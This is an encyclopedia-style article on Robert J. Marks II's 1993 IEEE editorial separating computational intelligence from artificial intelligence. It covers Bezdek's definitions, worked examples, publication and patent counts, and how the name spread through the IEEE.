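# Robert J. Marks II's 1993 editorial "Intelligence: Computational Versus Artificial"

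## The editorial and the definitions it relied on

"Intelligence: Computational Versus Artificial" is a three-page editorial by the American electrical engineer Robert J. Marks II. It appeared in September 1993 in *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks* (volume 4, number 5, pages 737–739), a journal of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). Marks argued that neural networks, fuzzy systems and evolutionary computation make up a field, computational intelligence (CI), that is distinct from artificial intelligence (AI). At the time, AI mostly meant programs that reason with symbols and hand-written rules. He included charts of the papers and patents in each field.

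In *Introduction*, which opens their edited book *Computational Intelligence: Imitating Life*, Zurada, Marks and Robinson (1994) reprinted both charts and cited the editorial in support of the new name. They also distinguished "artificial intelligence" from the capitalized "Artificial Intelligence", which shows most precisely where they put the boundary.

Marks was then at the University of Washington. According to Marks (2010), in *IEEE Computational Intelligence Society Roots*, a history of the organization's first decade, the IEEE Neural Networks Council (NNC) elected him its first president in January 1990. The council published the *Transactions*, and in 1992 Marks became the journal's third editor-in-chief. That year the journal went from four issues a year to six and its page budget rose from 640 to 960. By 1993 each issue had a print run of 9,650 copies. Marks had a stake in the field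 whose boundaries he was drawing, since he edited its journal and had led its IEEE body.

### The methods on each side

Symbolic AI represents knowledge as explicit symbols, such as words and logical statements, and draws conclusions by applying rules to them. Zurada and colleagues considered its most successful application to be the expert system, a program of if-then rules that developers obtain by questioning a specialist. In Mind Matters' interview transcript *Robert J. Marks* (2022), Marks gave the example of a stock trader whose rule is to buy Apple shares when one market index rises three points, a second falls one and a third rises three.

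A neural network consists of many simple units with weighted connections between them, and has no such list of rules. Each unit does very little, but the network as a whole can represent a complicated relation between inputs and outputs. The EOLSS encyclopedia article *Computational Intelligence* describes how a learning algorithm adjusts the weights automatically until the network performs the task.

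Fuzzy systems compute with degrees of membership. In ordinary set theory, a speed of 80 kilometers an hour either belongs to the set "fast" or does not. In the fuzzy set theory that Lotfi Zadeh of Berkeley published in 1965, it can belong to a degree of, say, 0.6, so calculations can use vague words like "fast".

Evolutionary computation imitates natural selection. A program scores a population of candidate solutions, drops the weak ones, varies the survivors at random and repeats the cycle over many generations. *An Introduction to Simulated Evolutionary Optimization* (Fogel, 1994), published in the same journal four months after the editorial, lists three main lines of this research: genetic algorithms, evolution strategies and evolutionary programming.

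### Why neural network researchers wanted another name

Part of the reason was an old quarrel. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, two leaders of symbolic AI, published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of an early kind of neural network. A simple perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. It can separate two classes only if a straight line (or, with more inputs, a flat plane) can divide them.

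The usual example of a function the perceptron cannot compute takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "yes" when exactly one of them is 1. Let the weights be w₁ and w₂ and the threshold θ. Outputting "yes" for each single input requires w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ, and outputting "no" when both inputs are 0 requires θ ≥ 0. But then w₁ + w₂ > 2θ ≥ θ, so any weights that meet these conditions also give "yes" when both inputs are 1, which is wrong.

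Marks said in the Mind Matters interview that *Perceptrons* derailed all of AI and ended its authors' own work in the field. In September 1993, the month of the editorial, the IEEE Neural Networks Council's newsletter, *CoNNections*, printed a claim by a student, Melvin Rader, that the book had effectively killed neural network research for about two decades. Minsky replied that the book was about which problems suitable networks exist for and how large those networks must grow, not about learning algorithms. He agreed that there had been little research between 1969 and about 1980. He thought this was partly because the book had shown one class of networks to be impractical for some recognition tasks, and partly because too many people had passed on "absurdly wrong summaries" of it. The newsletter's editor, Wesley Snyder, had been about to start a doctorate in cybernetics, the study of control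 and communication in machines and animals, when the book came out. He thought it was careful and quite limited in its criticism, but said the funding dried up anyway.

So it is uncertain how much damage the book did. There is better evidence of the hostility itself, some of it from the AI side. Duch, in *What is Computational Intelligence and what could it become?*, quotes the AI researcher Alan Mackworth, who recalled that the young field had established itself by "vigorously attacking and excluding" its rivals, among them neural networks and even probability theory. Marks's explanation of the new name fits this. He told his interviewer that the neural network group in the IEEE wanted a name to set it apart from AI, a term people then associated with Minsky and Papert.

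By the late 1980s the group also had a revival in neural network research to protect. Marks dates it to 1986, when John Hopfield and D. W. Tank showed how analog circuits could perform neural operations and David Rumelhart and colleagues demonstrated backpropagation. Backpropagation trains a network with several layers by passing the output error back through the connections to work out how much to correct each weight. Such networks can learn the two-input function that a simple perceptron cannot.

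Control engineers, who design regulators for machines and industrial plants, were also hostile, and objected to fuzzy logic as much as to neural networks. Marks reproduces a passage from the June 1993 issue of the IEEE's control magazine, published three months before the editorial, that dismissed the promises made for both as "pure unsupported claptrap which is pretentious and idolatrous in the extreme". Ebrahim Mamdani, a founder of fuzzy control, blamed such attitudes on a "cult of analyticity" in control research, meaning an excessive attachment to mathematical derivation. In 2010, Marks thought that working products had since settled the matter. But in 1993, neural and fuzzy researchers faced the same critics, which gave them a practical reason to stand together under one name.

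### Bezdek's line between data and knowledge

Zurada and colleagues took their definition of the new field from James Bezdek of the University of West Florida, a specialist in fuzzy pattern recognition. They credited his 1992 paper on neural networks, pattern recognition and intelligence with the first definition of CI.

Bezdek wrote that paper as a skeptic rather than a promoter. In its abstract, which he reprinted in 1998, he complained of a "feeding frenzy" around neural networks, in which researchers neglected questions such as stability, convergence and the validation of performance. He wanted careful terms because he thought loose ones, which he called "seductive semantics", encouraged people to expect too much. Marks and his colleagues used his definition to give a growing field its identity.

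Under the criterion, a system is computational if it works on numerical data, such as sensor readings, and nobody has also supplied it with human knowledge about the problem. Bezdek called pieces of such knowledge "knowledge tidbits". Adding them to a computational system makes it artificial.

In 1994 he gave a longer definition, which *Machine Learning Construction* (2019) reproduces. A computationally intelligent system must take in only low-level numerical data, be able to recognize patterns, and not use the kind of knowledge that AI programs use. It must also begin to show adaptability, fault tolerance, speed approaching that of humans, and an error rate close to theirs.

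The 1992 paper set the idea out as a grid of three levels (biological, artificial and computational) by three subjects (neural networks, pattern recognition and intelligence).

| | Neural networks | Pattern recognition | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Biological:** sensory input plus human knowledge | The brain | Finding structure in what the senses deliver | The mind: cognition, memory, action |
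| **Artificial:** sensor data plus knowledge tidbits | A computational network plus tidbits | Computational pattern recognition plus tidbits | CI plus tidbits |
| **Computational:** sensor data plus numerical computation | Brain-inspired models that process sensor data | Search for structure in numerical data | Low-level cognition in the style of the mind |

Bezdek joined the cells with subset signs. From left to right, neural networks are a subset of pattern recognition, which is a subset of intelligence. From bottom to top, the computational form of each is a subset of the artificial form, which is a subset of the biological form.

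Detecting credit card fraud, an early commercial use of neural networks, illustrates the difference between the lower two rows. A bank might ask an experienced investigator how thieves use stolen cards. The investigator answers that they spend quickly and far from the owner's home, so a programmer writes a rule to hold a purchase for review if it exceeds $500, takes place abroad and follows another purchase within the hour. That rule is a knowledge tidbit, and the program is an expert system.

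A second bank has records of thousands of past purchases, each labeled 1 if fraudulent and 0 if honest. It feeds the size of each purchase and its distance from home into a network, simplified here to a single unit with two weights that start at zero. The unit turns the weighted sum of these inputs into a score between 0 and 1, which is 0.5 for every purchase at first. If a fraudulent purchase has a standardized size of 1.2 and a standardized distance of 2.0, its score is 0.5 below the correct value of 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the program multiplies 0.1 by the error of 0.5 and by each input, then adds the results to the weights. The weights become 0.06 and 0.10, and the same purchase would now score about 0.57. After many thousands of such corrections, the weights separate most frauds from most honest purchases, although nobody has told the program how thieves behave.

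The second bank still relies on people, who chose the two measurements and decided which old purchases were fraudulent. These choices do not affect whether the network meets Bezdek's criterion, because the network receives only numbers.

The first bank can tell a customer which rule stopped a purchase, but the second can give only a table of weights. Marks describes a real case in which this difference mattered. In 1996 the Chicago police used a neural network to find officers similar to nearly 200 colleagues who had been dismissed or had resigned while under investigation. It picked out 91 officers from a force of 12,500. The police union objected, and a ruling barred the use of the results because there was no explanation for the network's choices.

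### Is computational intelligence part of AI?

Bezdek meant his subset signs literally. He considered CI a part of AI and was still defending that position more than twenty years later. The title of Marks's editorial, by contrast, sets the two against each other.

The conflict comes largely from Bezdek's use of "artificial" in two senses. He defined it as "man-made", as opposed to biological, which makes every computer program artificial and CI a part of AI. But his grid also reserves the artificial row for systems that contain knowledge tidbits and the computational row for systems that contain none. No system can belong to both rows, so in this second sense CI would be separate from AI.

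Zurada and colleagues separated the senses with capital letters. Neural networks, they wrote, can count as "artificial intelligence", but they do not properly belong to "Artificial Intelligence", the established research field. In set notation, their position was that CI ⊂ ai but CI ⊄ AI, and they presented it as compatible with Bezdek's. (The scan on Marks's website garbles both symbols. This reading follows from the distinction between small and capital letters, and from their remark that the two statements are "not inconsistent".)

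Bezdek had written AI in capitals, so the small letters were his colleagues' interpretation. The statement that CI is not a subset of AI means only that some of CI lies outside AI, so the two could still overlap heavily. Zurada and colleagues conceded that the boundary "is not distinct", but argued that the overlap was small because, in counts of publications, about one AI entry in seven also came under CI. Those counts are evidence of how authors described their papers, and two groups of researchers can use different terms while working on the same problem, as the two banks do.

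Other researchers related the two fields differently. In a 2009 encyclopedia chapter, Bart Craenen and A. E. Eiben found three positions in the literature: CI as an alternative to AI, as a part of it, or as the larger field that contains it. They reported that most of those who had written on the question saw two different areas. Duch took the third position. He defined CI as the study of problems for which no effective algorithm exists, and made AI the part of it that deals with reasoning, planning and other higher cognition. He also pointed out an awkward result of Bezdek's definition, which is that a chess program that searches through possible moves can play better than any human and still not count as computationally intelligent.

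### The fuzzy controller and the rival definitions

Bezdek's distinction is harder to apply to a fuzzy controller whose rules come from an expert, which is itself a computational intelligence system. In the Mind Matters interview, Marks described how one person uses words like "faster" and "slow down", without numbers, to guide another who is backing up a car. Two such instructions are enough for a small controller: if the wall is far, go fast; if the wall is near, go slow.

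Suppose "near" is true to degree 1 at the wall and falls evenly to 0 at four meters, while "far" rises from 0 to 1 over the same distance. Suppose also that "slow" means 0.2 meters per second and "fast" means 1.0. At one meter from the wall, "near" is true to degree 0.75 and "far" to degree 0.25. One common method averages the speeds from the two instructions, weighted by those degrees, which gives 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 1.0 = 0.4 meters per second. The car slows smoothly as it approaches the wall.

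The controller takes in a number from a sensor and puts out a number, as a computational system should. But the two rules, the four-meter limit and the meaning of "slow" all come from a person who knows how to park. They are knowledge tidbits, like the fraud investigator's rule. On a strict reading of Bezdek, the controller therefore belongs to AI, even though fuzzy systems are one of the three pillars of CI. Marks described fuzzy logic as a way to make expert systems work. Zurada and colleagues claimed only "certain topics of fuzzy systems" for the new field, so they may have seen this difficulty.

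A later description, IEEE's *Computational Intelligence*, distinguishes CI from classical AI by its emphasis on learning from data and its tolerance of uncertainty, in place of explicitly programmed rules. This wording does not settle how to classify the parking controller either, because the controller tolerates uncertainty but learns nothing and consists of explicitly programmed rules. Bezdek's criterion classifies pure cases well, but many working systems were mixtures. Bonissone's *Soft computing* describes fuzzy controllers that engineers build as neural networks and tune by backpropagation, and others that they tune with genetic algorithms. If an engineer used recorded parking maneuvers to correct the four-meter limit, the parking controller's classification could also change, because it would then combine an expert's rules with numbers from data.

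Evolutionary computation fits his 1994 wording poorly for another reason. A genetic algorithm that schedules games, one of the applications in the 1994 book, has no obvious pattern recognition component. Two of the three pillars of CI therefore did not fit easily within its best-known definition.

David Fogel, who worked on evolutionary methods, attacked the definition in a 1995 review of that book, published in Marks's own journal. He argued that no definition containing the word "intelligence" could leave out adaptation, by which he meant evolutionary adaptation. Russell Eberhart, president of the NNC when the editorial appeared, reached a similar position in work from 1995 onward and came close to treating computational intelligence and adaptation as synonyms. Eberhart and Shi (2011), in *Computational Intelligence*, still began their chapter on definitions with adaptation.

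Adaptation is the first of the four traits Bezdek adds to his rule about data and knowledge, whereas Fogel and Eberhart make it central. Their definition easily includes the genetic algorithm, and it includes the fuzzy controller once something tunes it. It excludes the parking controller, whose rules are fixed, but it would seem to include an expert system that revised its own rules from experience, which is just the kind of program Marks wanted to keep out of CI. Defining CI by adaptation suits evolutionary computation better than Bezdek's definition does, but it gives less support for separating CI from AI.

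Bezdek answered in 1998 with a chapter called *Computational Intelligence Defined – By Everyone!* He described it as an addition to the "pretty amusing literature" on what he had meant, and gave his opinion on why the term had become so popular. The chapter did not persuade his colleagues to return to the 1992 criterion. He later wrote that academics had rejected the criterion because they wanted more from the term than he was willing to offer.

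## The counts of papers and patents

Marks supported the distinction between CI and AI with counts of papers and patents as well as definitions. Zurada and colleagues printed the totals and search terms alongside his charts. They wrote that the figures confirmed "the separate identities" of the two fields, but called such statistics an imperfect measure of a field's vitality.

### How the searches worked

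The paper counts came from INSPEC, a database that the IEEE compiled with its British counterpart, the IEE. INSPEC held titles, authors and abstracts from more than 4,000 journals, along with books, reports and conference records, mostly in physics, electrical engineering, electronics and computer science. It had gained over a million entries since 1989. The patent counts came from CASSIS, a database of US patents. The searches followed the July 1993 update of INSPEC and the July 20 update of CASSIS.

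Each search picked out the entries that contained at least one word or phrase from a list:

- **Neural networks:** "neural net", "neural network" and "neurocomputer", in the singular or plural.
- **Computational intelligence:** all the neural network terms, plus "fuzzy", "genetic algorithm", "evolutionary programming" and "artificial life".
- **Artificial intelligence:** "artificial intelligence", "expert system", "machine intelligence" and "intelligent system".

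An entry that matched both the CI and the AI list counted toward both totals.

The INSPEC searches also covered journal titles, so a paper could be counted in a category because of the journal it appeared in. Any article in *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks* would match the neural network list, whatever its subject. Fogel's survey of evolutionary methods appeared there in January 1994, too late for these searches, but the journal's title alone would have made it match. Every article in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* would likewise count as AI.

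### What the totals contain

| Field | INSPEC entries | US patents |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 16,574 | 262 |
| Fuzzy systems | 4,811 | 109 |
| **All CI** | **21,307** | **384** |
| Expert systems | 15,575 | 131 |
| **All AI** | **28,166** | **266** |

AI had more papers overall, but CI was growing faster and had overtaken it by 1991, with 7,050 entries against 6,540. The chart of papers stops at 1991 because the data for 1992 were incomplete. Patents rose even more steeply, with the United States issuing 168 CI patents in 1992, one more than in the previous six years combined. Expert systems had fewer papers each year but more patents. Zurada and colleagues noted that patent data lag behind research, which may explain part of the difference.

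Neural networks account for about 78% of the CI entries and most of the growth in the CI chart. Evolutionary computation adds little to the total. Of the 4,811 fuzzy entries, 12% also matched the neural network list, so the two subjects together cover about 20,800 different entries. The remaining 500 or so, about 2% of CI, matched only the evolutionary and artificial life terms. This figure understates the number of papers on evolutionary methods, because some also mentioned neural networks or fuzzy systems, and because the search terms did not include "evolution strategy", the name of one of the field's three main lines of research.

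Expert systems similarly make up 55% of the AI entries, so the charts largely compare a rising technique with a declining one.

In the 1994 text, Zurada and colleagues wrote that over half of the neural network entries, 7,429 of them, were associated with IEEE activities, but 7,429 is only 45% of 16,574. The scan on Marks's website clearly shows 7,429, but it garbles other characters, and a single wrong digit could explain the discrepancy, since 8,429 would be 51%. With either figure, neural network research had much closer ties to the IEEE than AI did, as only 5,832 AI entries, or 21%, had an IEEE connection. This is fairly good evidence that the two fields had different professional communities, but it doesn't establish that they were different kinds of research.

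### How separate were the two literatures?

Zurada and colleagues argued that CI and AI are separate because only 14% of the AI entries, or about 3,940, also counted as CI. But testing their claim that CI is not a subset of AI requires the share of CI entries that also counted as AI. That share is about 18.5% if both totals cover the same years, which they probably do. The text gives no starting year for the AI total, but four and a half years at the 1991 rate would produce about 29,400 entries, close to the 28,166 reported.

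So more than four-fifths of the CI entries used none of the four AI terms. The search lists record only vocabulary and don't define the fields, so this doesn't establish whether CI and AI are separate. Papers on the two banks' programs, for example, could fall under different terms even though both programs look for fraud.

For patents, Zurada and colleagues wrote that "only one third" fell into both categories, without saying one third of what. If they meant a third of the AI patents, about 89 patents were in both. If they meant a third of the CI patents, the number is 128, and if they meant a third of all the different patents, it is about 163, which would be 61% of the AI patents. On any of these readings, the two vocabularies appeared together more often in patents than in papers. This weakens the case that the two fields are separate, because Zurada and colleagues considered patents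 especially useful for following applications.

A percentage such as 14% is also hard to judge without knowing how much overlap to expect. A measure called association strength, which van Eck and Waltman (2008), in *Bibliometric Mapping of the Computational Intelligence Field*, applied to later CI research, provides a baseline. Suppose that a database holds m papers, that cᵢ of them mention one subject and cⱼ mention another, and that cᵢⱼ mention both. The association strength is then

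a = m × cᵢⱼ / (cᵢ × cⱼ).

A value of 1 means that the subjects occur together as often as they would by chance, and a value of 2 means twice as often. Taking m as one million, the 1993 figures give these results:

| Pair of subjects | Reported overlap | Association strength |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy systems and expert systems | 22% of fuzzy entries | 14.1 |
| Fuzzy systems and neural networks | 12% of fuzzy entries | 7.2 |
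| CI and AI | 14% of AI entries | 6.6 |
| Neural networks and AI | 10% of AI entries | 6.0 |

All four values are high partly because INSPEC contains many physics and electronics papers that mention none of these subjects. Comparing the rows is more informative and does not depend on the exact size of the database.

The strongest link in the table, between fuzzy systems and expert systems, crosses the boundary between CI and AI. It was about twice as strong as the link between fuzzy systems and neural networks, their supposed partners in CI. More than 1,000 fuzzy entries also mentioned expert systems, which fits Marks's description of fuzzy logic as a way to make expert systems work. Neural networks were only slightly more closely associated with fuzzy systems than with AI. The counts therefore give some support to the idea that neural network research had its own literature, but very little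 to the idea that it formed one field with fuzzy systems. They provide even less evidence about evolutionary computation, because Zurada and colleagues gave no separate total for it.

### How the search words shaped the result

Most of the CI terms name techniques, and a paper about a technique nearly always names it. The AI terms, apart from "expert system", name the whole field or its products in general. A paper on automated planning or theorem proving, both standard AI subjects, would count as AI only if it also used one of these broad terms or appeared in a journal with one in its title. The AI list also left out "knowledge-based system" and "logic programming". CI led by only 510 entries in 1991, so a few more AI terms could have reversed the order.

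"Intelligent system" probably had the opposite effect on the overlap. Marks recalled in his history that it was the working name for the combination of neural networks, fuzzy systems and evolutionary computation until April 1992. A neural network researcher who used the council's phrase in an abstract would therefore have added to the AI count. "Computational intelligence" was not among the search terms, so the CI total does not show how many researchers had adopted the new name.

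Others at the time counted neural networks and fuzzy logic as part of AI. In an extract reprinted by *AI Magazine*, Hugh McKellar of *KMWorld* described a US Department of Commerce assessment that put the world AI market in 1993 at about $900 million, including neural networks, fuzzy logic, expert systems, robotics and speech recognition. If Marks had counted papers this way, about 98% of his CI entries would also have been AI entries, instead of 18.5%.

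Patents are also hard to count because their titles may not reveal the techniques they use. Greg Aharonian, who ran the Internet Patent News Service, posted a running list of neural network patents, adding "newly encountered" ones as well as new ones and explaining some of the titles in brackets. The CASSIS searches covered abstracts as well as titles, which would have helped, but they could still miss a patent that described a network in other words.

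Even the growth figures need a baseline, since a field's paper count can rise just because publishing as a whole is growing. Marks accounted for this in his 2010 history by charting neural network and fuzzy papers as a percentage of all IEEE papers as well as in absolute numbers. The IEEE's annual output had risen from 23,260 papers in 1985 to 214,117 in 2008. The 1993 figures had no such correction, but general growth is unlikely to explain why CI overtook AI in so short a period, since it would have raised both.

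### Later studies of the two fields

Van Eck and Waltman wrote that there were few bibliometric studies of CI, meaning statistical studies of its publications. They knew of only two earlier ones, both confined to neural networks and based on data from the 1980s and early 1990s. They examined whether the three parts of CI belonged together, a question the 1993 counts had left open.

In *Visualizing the Computational Intelligence Field*, van Eck, Waltman and colleagues (2006) analyzed 1,149 abstracts from the 2002 World Congress on Computational Intelligence and 1,687 from the 2006 congress. They identified the technical concepts in each abstract and calculated the association strength of every pair. A computer program then placed the concepts on a map, with strongly associated ones close together. The 2006 map had three clusters, which matched neural networks, fuzzy systems and evolutionary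 computation "almost perfectly".

Neural networks and fuzzy systems lay closer to each other than to evolutionary computation, which had moved further from neural networks since 2002. The researchers took this shift to mean that more people were studying evolutionary methods on their own and fewer were combining them with other computational intelligence techniques. Control dominated the fuzzy systems cluster, but concepts such as fuzzy clustering, which sorts data into overlapping groups, appeared among the neural network concepts.

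Van Eck and Waltman then extended the work to three IEEE journals and three conference series from 1996 to 2005, and found much the same result. Neural networks and fuzzy systems were "fairly intertwined", while evolutionary computation was relatively independent. The first two fields had more in common by then than the 1993 figures suggest. But both studies used only publications from the IEEE's CI community, so neither could measure the distance between CI and AI.

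In the 2006 study, van Eck and colleagues also concluded that researchers did not agree on whether support vector machines, which learn from examples to separate classes of data, belonged to CI. The method appeared in 29 abstracts in 2002 and 77 in 2006, mostly at the neural network conference, but two recent CI textbooks left it out. It would seem to clearly meet Bezdek's test for CI, which is that a system uses numerical data without human knowledge.

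No bibliometric study from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat the comparison of CI with AI. The closest recent work, *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), analyzes 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. It divides AI into five subfields: computer vision, machine learning, natural language processing, web and information retrieval, and a narrower category also called AI. It reports lasting differences between the five, for example in how much each collaborates with industry. It has no category for CI, so its data cannot show whether a separate CI literature survives.

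Other recent work treats neural networks as part of AI. *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (2025) traces how widely citations of AI-related papers spread across neuroscience. It links peaks between the 1970s and the 1990s to the symbolic and neural network stages in the history of AI. In a patent analysis published by the Royal Society, machine learning is the largest subfield of AI, and neural networks are its most prominent category. The 1993 searches counted every neural network patent as CI, but counted it as AI only if its title or abstract also contained one of the four AI terms.

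## How the name spread through the IEEE

The best evidence for how the name spread is the history of the NNC, because none of the searches behind the 1993 charts looked for the words "computational intelligence". The council took up the three subjects before it had a name for them. In January 1990 its official field of interest was neural networks alone. At a meeting in July 1991, its administrative committee widened this to "biologically and linguistically motivated computational paradigms", which covered neural networks, genetic algorithms, evolutionary programming, fuzzy systems and combinations of them. According to Marks, the committee also discussed a joint congress on these subjects at that meeting, under the working title World Congress on Intelligent Systems.

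The council then wanted to use the same words in its own name. On March 8, 1992, during the council's first conference on fuzzy systems, the committee voted to rename it the IEEE Intelligent Systems Council. The conference drew 512 people, 314 of them from American industry, so the name "Neural Networks Council" was already too narrow. The change needed approval from the IEEE's Technical Activities Board, on which both the institute's councils and its societies have a vote. Marks records that the board eventually defeated the motion.

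### The emails of April 1992

Marks recalls that no one was "really in love with" the phrase "intelligent systems", which had unwelcome associations with AI and was already used in other ways. His history reprints part of the email exchange that led to its replacement.

On the afternoon of April 9, 1992, Bezdek wrote to the council's four officers and to Marks, its past president, under the subject line "NEW name of council". His one-sentence message suggested "the COMPUTATIONAL INTELLIGENCE COUNCIL, later to become the COMPUTATIONAL INTELLIGENCE SOCIETY". Eberhart, then the president, replied that night that he liked the idea very much "despite the somewhat sick (sic) acronym", CIC, and gave it his vote. He thought the name was more descriptive than "intelligent systems", and found both of those words "a little overworked". Just after midnight on April 12, Marks proposed that the 1994 congress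 take the new name too, and added, "ohhhh ... I just had a shiver". The committee renamed the congress on June 7.

Nobody in these emails argues that neural networks and fuzzy systems belong to a different field from AI. Bezdek had a definition of CI in his paper of the same year, but he did not mention it, and Eberhart's reasons were about the words. Marks (1994) made the connection with AI in *Greetings from the Technical Director*, in the program of the 1994 congress, where he explained that "Intelligent Systems" had a specific meaning in the AI community that did not fit the contents of the congress. Since he reprinted only part of the exchange, the officers may have discussed this in 1992 as well. From what survives, though, they seem to have picked the name quickly and without much theory. The editorial came out 17 months later and defended a choice they had already made.

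### The board's refusal

In December 1993, Eberhart (1993), in *President's Message*, his last column as president, called it his biggest disappointment that the IEEE's Technical Activities Board had refused to let the council rename itself the "Council on Computational Intelligence". He thought the refusal illogical, because the council was active in every area the name covered and was about to hold a world congress under it. He blamed "at least one very large society" that was jealous of its "turf", but did not name it.

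Eberhart and Marks disagree about which name the board turned down. The council may have made two requests, or it may have reworded its first request after the April emails. Eberhart wrote at the time and Marks 17 years later, so Eberhart is probably the better witness to what the board finally refused.

If the other societies in the dispute thought CI was part of their own fields, the editorial's definitions and charts were a useful reply because they showed CI as a separate field. There is no direct evidence that Marks wrote it for this purpose. Eberhart does not date the refusal, which could have come before or after September 1993, and a journal for neural network researchers was not an obvious place to lobby a board drawn from the whole institute.

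### The 1994 congress and its book

The first World Congress on Computational Intelligence (WCCI) took place at a Walt Disney World hotel in Orlando, Florida, from June 26 to July 2, 1994. The council was advertising it in *CoNNections* by September 1993, the month the editorial appeared. The congress combined the council's conferences on neural networks and fuzzy systems with a new one on evolutionary computation. Marks, the congress's technical director, said they were combined so that people would have fewer conferences to attend and the fields would learn from one another. He called the idea "noble - and risky".

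The three conferences kept their own chairs and lists of topics, but all three lists invited work that combined the methods, such as fuzzy neural systems and evolutionary computation for neural networks. In the call for papers, the IEEE Neural Networks Council's *IEEE World Congress on Computational Intelligence*, the organizers used "computational intelligence" both for the whole event and for one of the neural network conference's 31 topics, listed between associative memory and cognitive science.

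To link the conferences, the organizers added a symposium of invited talks and published them as *Computational Intelligence: Imitating Life*. Zurada, Marks and Robinson (1994), in *Preface*, wrote that to their knowledge no earlier volume had brought the parts of CI together. It sold poorly. Marks's history lists the sales of the council's books up to 1995:

| Book | Year | Copies sold |
|---|---|---|
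| *Fuzzy Models for Pattern Recognition* (Bezdek and Pal) | 1992 | 3,005 |
| *Neural Networks: Theoretical Foundations and Analysis* (Lau) | 1992 | 2,890 |
| *Artificial Neural Networks* (Sánchez-Sinencio and Lau) | 1992 | 2,309 |
| *Neural Networks: A Comprehensive Foundation* (Haykin) | 1994 | 1,594 |
| *Neuro-Control Systems* (Gupta and Rao) | 1994 | 684 |
| *Computational Intelligence: Imitating Life* | 1994 | 197 |

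The comparison is a little unfair, because everyone at the congress received a free copy, the 1992 books had been on sale for longer, and Haykin's book was a textbook, which helps sales. Even so, buyers in the mid-1990s seem to have wanted books on neural networks or fuzzy systems, and not yet books on CI.

### From council to society

Other uses of the name followed quickly. In April 1995 the council and a financial engineers' association held a conference in New York called Computational Intelligence for Financial Engineering, which 231 people attended. A second book with "computational intelligence" in its title came out of a conference in Perth later that year. In 1996 Royal Holloway, a college of the University of London, offered a master's degree in computational intelligence. Marks believes this was the first degree with the term in its title.

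On June 22, 1995, the council's committee directed its president to begin turning the council into the Computational Intelligence Society "on as early a date as possible". An IEEE council is a joint body of existing societies (this one had fifteen by the end of 1993) and, unlike a society, cannot have local chapters. Eberhart had argued against the change in his farewell column. He thought the council benefited from having the best people of its member societies on its committee, and that it would be very hard to "surgically remove" CI from those societies. His reasoning is in some tension with the editorial's, because if CI was spread across most of the IEEE's subjects, it was less like a separate field and more like a set of methods that many fields shared.

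Walter Karplus, the president at the time of the 1995 motion, offered another definition in June 1996, which Bezdek (2016) quotes in a retrospective: "CI substitutes intensive computation for insight into how the system works". Karplus added that classical control theorists had shunned all three methods, and that CI unified them. His description fits the neural network that detects card fraud, but not the fuzzy parking controller, because its two rules encode someone's insight into how to park.

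The name change in the second half of Bezdek's one-sentence email took more than a decade, much longer than the committee had hoped, and the sources disagree about the dates. In the introduction to his history, Marks puts the creation of the IEEE Neural Networks Society in 1990, but this must be a slip, since his list of presidents gives 2002, as does IEEE's *Computational Intelligence Society*. Marks dates the final change of name to 2003, while the IEEE page and Di Stefano's *IEEE Computational Intelligence Society* give 2004. Perhaps the IEEE approved the name in 2003 and began using it in 2004.

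Sources also differ on when CI became an umbrella term. Marks gives 1994 in his introduction, although his appendix prints the emails of 1992. Bezdek says the three disciplines were first publicized as CI in 1993. These dates are compatible if they refer to different events. The officers chose the name in 1992, Marks argued for it in his 1993 editorial, and the first joint congress met under it in 1994.

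### Earlier and competing uses

The name "computational intelligence" was not new in 1992. Zurada and colleagues acknowledged in their preface that Gordon McCalla and Nick Cercone had apparently coined it, and that another conference series and a journal already used it. McCalla and Cercone launched the journal, *Computational Intelligence*, in Canada in February 1985, and explained in its first issue that the name "seems short enough to be catchy". Bezdek admired the honesty of this remark. The journal publishes mainstream AI research, including the symbolic kind from which Marks wanted to distinguish his field.

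AI researchers went on using "computational intelligence" in their own way. In 1998 David Poole, Alan Mackworth and Randy Goebel published a logic-based AI textbook called *Computational Intelligence: A Logical Approach*. Mackworth later recalled how early AI researchers had attacked and excluded neural networks.

These other uses make it hard to measure the success of the IEEE's version. Marks reported that in August 2009 the phrase got about 727,000 hits on Google, 114,000 on Google Scholar and 12,000 in the IEEE's online library. The first two figures include the Canadian journal, the textbook and other uses of the phrase. The IEEE count is a better guide to use within the IEEE, but it does not show what each writer meant by the phrase.

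### How much did the editorial contribute?

The works that cite the editorial are mostly about what CI means. Marks and his co-editors cited it to support the name in the introduction to their 1994 book, and Bezdek listed it in the references of his 1998 chapter. Craenen and Eiben covered Marks's definition in their 2009 encyclopedia chapter, along with those of Bezdek, Fogel and Eberhart. Bezdek cited the editorial again in 2016. The editorial has a place in the history of the term, but three of these four mentions come from Marks or from Bezdek, his colleague on the council.

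Marks, too, gave the editorial little attention. His chronology for 1993 includes the journal's print run, a best paper award and a chart of patents, but has no entry for the editorial. He explains where the term came from by reprinting the emails.

Libraries alone took about 1,000 copies of each issue of the *Transactions*, so many more readers probably met the argument in the editorial than in a book that sold 197 copies. It may have been the first explanation of the new name for engineers who had not heard about the emails or seen an advertisement for the congress. But an explanation in a single issue is easy to forget. The congress, the degree and eventually the society kept the name in front of people and gave them practical reasons to use it. By 2006, the society had about 7,000 members, according to Baylor University's *Baylor Professor Named Chapter Chair of Computational Intelligence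 Society*. The name would very likely have spread without the editorial, since the council had committed itself to the congress more than a year earlier.

Bezdek gave a less flattering explanation in 1998 and repeated it in *IEEE Systems, Man, & Cybernetics Magazine* (2016). He thought engineers had become disenchanted with AI, whose early goals had been unrealistically high, and that scientists are eager for new terms that help sell papers, grant proposals and products. He pointed out that the methods were much older than the name, with neural networks dating from 1943, evolutionary computation from 1954 and fuzzy sets from 1965. He called CI a good buzzword and described the argument over CI and AI as a turf war of sorts between the people who said they worked in each.

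By 2016 he considered the argument "pretty moot". AI textbooks covered all three CI methods, and at least one CI journal counted symbolic AI as part of its subject. Although he had proposed the name, he no longer thought it very important to settle what the term meant.

### The society today

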